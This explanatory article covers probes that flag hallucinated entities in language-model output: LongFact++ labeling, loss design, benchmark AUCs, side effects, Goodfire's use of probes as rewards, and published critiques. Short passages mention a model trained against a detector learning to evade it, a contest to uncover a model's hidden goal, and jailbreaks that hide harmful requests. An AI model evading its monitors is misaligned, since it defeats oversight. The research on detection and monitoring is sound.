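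The drawback is that many factual errors connect real things wrongly. For example, the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real academy and a real year but may be false of the person described. The team defined entities loosely, so the labeling process marked some whole phrases like this one, but the median marked span was only five tokens.

### Making the labels

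The team first needed prompts that would draw specific details out of a model. An existing set, LongFact, has 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, but models often answered them vaguely. The team's own set, LongFact++, is about ten times larger. Most of its prompts are questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest are requests for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark American court cases. (Models often refused to discuss less famous cases.) Each prompt ends with a request for as many names, numbers and dates as possible.

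Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labeled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". An entity counted as supported only if it was both real and correct in context. The team treated both other labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail that Claude couldn't confirm counted as invented. Claude occasionally labeled text that wasn't in the answer, and the team discarded any span that didn't match the answer word for word.

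A human annotator checked 50 random spans without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with 84% of them. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. In a larger test, the team had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages as dialogue and plant 904 errors in them. The labeling process caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Claude never picked out the other 175 errors for checking. The labels on ordinary model output are probably somewhat less accurate, because Wikipedia facts are easy to look up.

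These mistakes affect the results as well as the training. Claude also labeled the long-form test answers, so the detector's scores on them measure agreement with Claude rather than factual accuracy. When the team relabeled 224 answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4, the AUC rose by only about 0.01. This is reassuring, although the two Claude models may make some of the same mistakes.

### The probe and its training

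The detector is a linear probe that scores every token:

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w · h*ᵢ + *b*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation for token *i* at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and σ is the logistic function. The output *p*ᵢ estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest *p*ᵢ among its tokens.

Penalizing the probe for every token it gets wrong causes trouble with a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be false. Suppose the whole phrase is labeled as invented, and the probe scores its tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The standard penalty for a token labeled as invented is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probe's score, so the total is 2.3 + 2.3 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 6.3. Nearly all of that comes from tokens with nothing wrong in them, so training would push the probe to flag words like "born".

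Penalizing only the highest-scoring token gives −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, so the probe loses little by ignoring the harmless words. If the year is in fact correct, the same scores cost −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.3. The probe therefore has to keep every token of a sound entity low, but needs only one high score in an invented one. The full loss combines the two approaches:

loss = (1 − ω) × (penalties for all tokens) + ω × (penalties for each entity's highest-scoring token)

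During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The probe first gets feedback at every token, which keeps early training stable, and then learns to focus on the most informative tokens. Because tokens outside entities greatly outnumber those inside them, the team gave entity tokens ten times the weight of other tokens in the first term.

The team also trained a LoRA probe. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. Training these matrices together with the probe changes the model itself in ways that make its hallucinations easier to detect.

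The entity paper had searched for individual SAE latents, while the detector relies on probes. Nanda, Obeso's supervisor, described a similar change in outlook in the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He argued that monitoring has to be cheap, because an expensive monitor could double the cost of running Google's Gemini. His team had compared SAEs with simpler tools for spotting harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. When the interviewer cited a 99.9% detection rate for a probe, Nanda warned that people would be more impressed than they should be. He still saw value in SAEs, and one of his favorite results was a contest to find a model's hidden goal, which a team with an SAE won. Obeso and colleagues make their own case for probes on grounds of simplicity and cost.

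### How well it works

The main rival method is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's meaning varies when it answers repeatedly. For each entity, the team cut the answer off just before it, had the model continue ten times, and grouped continuations with the same meaning. If *p*(*c*) is the share of continuations in group *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

If all ten continuations give the same birth year, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two years, it is 0.69, and if they give ten different years, it is 2.3. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. The method takes a lot of compute, and it misses errors that the model makes consistently. It also works poorly for open-ended writing, where continuations may differ because there are many true things to say next.

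The team trained its main probes on about 25,000 labeled answers from five models. The next table gives the AUCs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy takes less compute and measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
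| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers, including the medical ones, which were absent from the training data. The trivia scores are somewhat inflated because the team kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. On trivia, token entropy even scored higher than the linear probe for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 to 0.92.

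The most surprising test is MATH, whose solutions contain no entities to check, so the team took the highest token score in each solution and compared it with whether the final answer was correct. The probes must be picking up something broader than invented names. This result doesn't depend on Claude's web searches.

Asking the model whether a sentence it wrote contained a hallucination worked much worse. On long answers, the AUCs for the two Llama models were only 0.58 to 0.68.

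Linear probes generalized better when trained on long answers than on trivia. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of specialized probes on trivia questions. Trivia is far cheaper to label, but probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however much trivia the team added.

A LoRA probe attached to one model can also detect hallucinations in text that another model wrote, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. Because the probe has no access to the other model's internal uncertainty, it must be relying on its own model's knowledge or on features of the text. Probes on larger models did better, which is consistent with the use of model knowledge, though larger models also had more LoRA weights to train.

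Even with an AUC of 0.90, the LoRA probe would make many errors in use. When the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of sound entities in LongFact answers, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In a batch of answers with 200 invented and 1,000 sound entities, it would catch about 145 of the invented ones, miss about 55 and wrongly flag 100 sound ones, so about two in five of its warnings would be false. Some of those apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

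### The cost to the model

Unlike a linear probe, a LoRA probe changes the model that writes the answers. The main LoRA results come from a version with only weak protection against side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, that version's answers won 34% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would mean equal quality. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%.

Obeso and colleagues instead recommend adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. In the 8B model, setting this penalty at half the total loss avoided most of the damage. The model won 53% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, and the detector's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

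Some side effects looked useful. For example, with weak protection and the probe at the final layer, Llama 3.3 70B gave the wrong name for a referee but immediately added that it could not confirm the name. The team calls such examples anecdotal.

### Stopping an answer

The team also used live detection to interrupt the model as it answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The detectors were LoRA probes trained with the recommended penalty. Whenever a token scored above 0.5, the system stopped generating and returned an "I don't know" response. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

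Per 1,000 questions, the original model gives about 212 right answers and 549 wrong ones, while the monitored model gives about 96 right and 95 wrong. The system removes most of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for production and that this trade-off made it impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

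### Probes as a training signal

Goodfire, an interpretability company, found another use for the prompts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and receives rewards based on how good they are. According to Goodfire's post on the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, checking facts by web search is too slow and expensive to supply rewards on that scale. A probe can be trained once to imitate the fact-checker and then score attempts cheaply.

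Goodfire took the questions from LongFact++, but collected its own labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and used probes that combine information from several tokens. One probe locates entities and another classifies each as hallucinated or not. When the second probe flags an entity, the model reconsiders it and can keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward includes these scores. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini as the judge.

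The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but the retrained model alone accounts for only 10 points of that. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes makes later errors less likely, which accounts for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves account for the remaining 13. Even without retraining, the monitor and inserted corrections cut hallucinations by roughly 30%. The monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of its alarms were correct. Goodfire graded the results with the same Gemini setup that had produced the training labels, so shared labeling errors could make the results look better than they are.

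Training a model against a detector could teach it to evade the detector. To reduce this risk, Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write false text that the probes score as accurate, but separate checks using Gemini found fewer hallucinations, and the model made about as many factual claims as before.

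### A failure on Apertus

The Apertus project, led by ETH Zürich, the Swiss university EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, tried the detector on a model outside the original five. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes worked on Llama 3.1 8B but at first failed on the project's own 8B model. The original recipe reads a layer near the end, and in Apertus, activations grow about a hundredfold in length toward the deeper layers. A probe's weighted sum grows with them, which can push its output to 0 or 1 and make training unstable. After the team normalized the activations and fixed numerical precision problems, the AUC reached 0.90.

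The signal was already present, but the method had to be adjusted to detect it. The diagnosis also gave the Apertus team a reason to revisit how it controls activation growth in training. The team also used the refusal paper to remove refusal from each release candidate, so that its safety review could test what the model could do.

### Do the critiques apply?

Several studies report that hallucination probes transfer poorly. The broadest is *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025), which mainly uses RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers to one of the dataset's three tasks, turning structured data into text. A rule that flagged every answer to that task and nothing else reached an AUC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of a leading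 detector. When detectors were trained on RAGTruth and tested on another dataset, or the reverse, their scores fell to near chance.

These are mostly a different kind of hallucination, in which an answer contradicts its source document but can still be true about the world. Obeso and colleagues explicitly excluded such errors from what they aimed to detect. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower detection targets, such as whether a model knows an entity, and cite the entity paper for this example.

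The critics' warning about shortcuts still matters, because a probe could score well on LongFact++ by learning that citations are often fake and cities usually real. Obeso and colleagues' probes did about equally well within each common type of entity, which is evidence against this. HealthBench and MATH also test the probes on new data, as the critics ask, although Claude labeled the HealthBench answers as well.

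Transfer between languages is less clear. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on short answers in either English or Arabic and tested them in the other language. The detectors transferred in most of the six models, but always with some loss in performance. They used changes between layers, attention patterns and token probabilities, so the result is only suggestive for Obeso's probes. Obeso and colleagues excluded non-English conversations from HealthBench, so that test doesn't show whether their probes work in other languages.

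Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. In the five largest, the model's confidence in its own words predicted errors better than a probe did. This fits the trivia result for Llama 3.1 8B, where token entropy beat the linear probe, but it is weak evidence about long answers, where Obeso and colleagues found such measures weakest. Roy and colleagues also had far less training data than Obeso and colleagues, and used only the activations just before the answer and at its first few tokens.

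They also found that steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the wrong answers, in any model or at any of six strengths. An exact zero is surprising, since even random disturbance might fix an answer or two. But the general failure is easy to believe, because pushing a model's activations toward "true" can't make it recall a fact it doesn't know. Obeso and colleagues did not use their probe this way, and a detector can stop a wrong answer without correcting it. Goodfire tried to correct answers by training the model to reconsider flagged claims instead of steering it. By Gemini's grading, this corrected 22% of the hallucinations caught and properly retracted another 36%.
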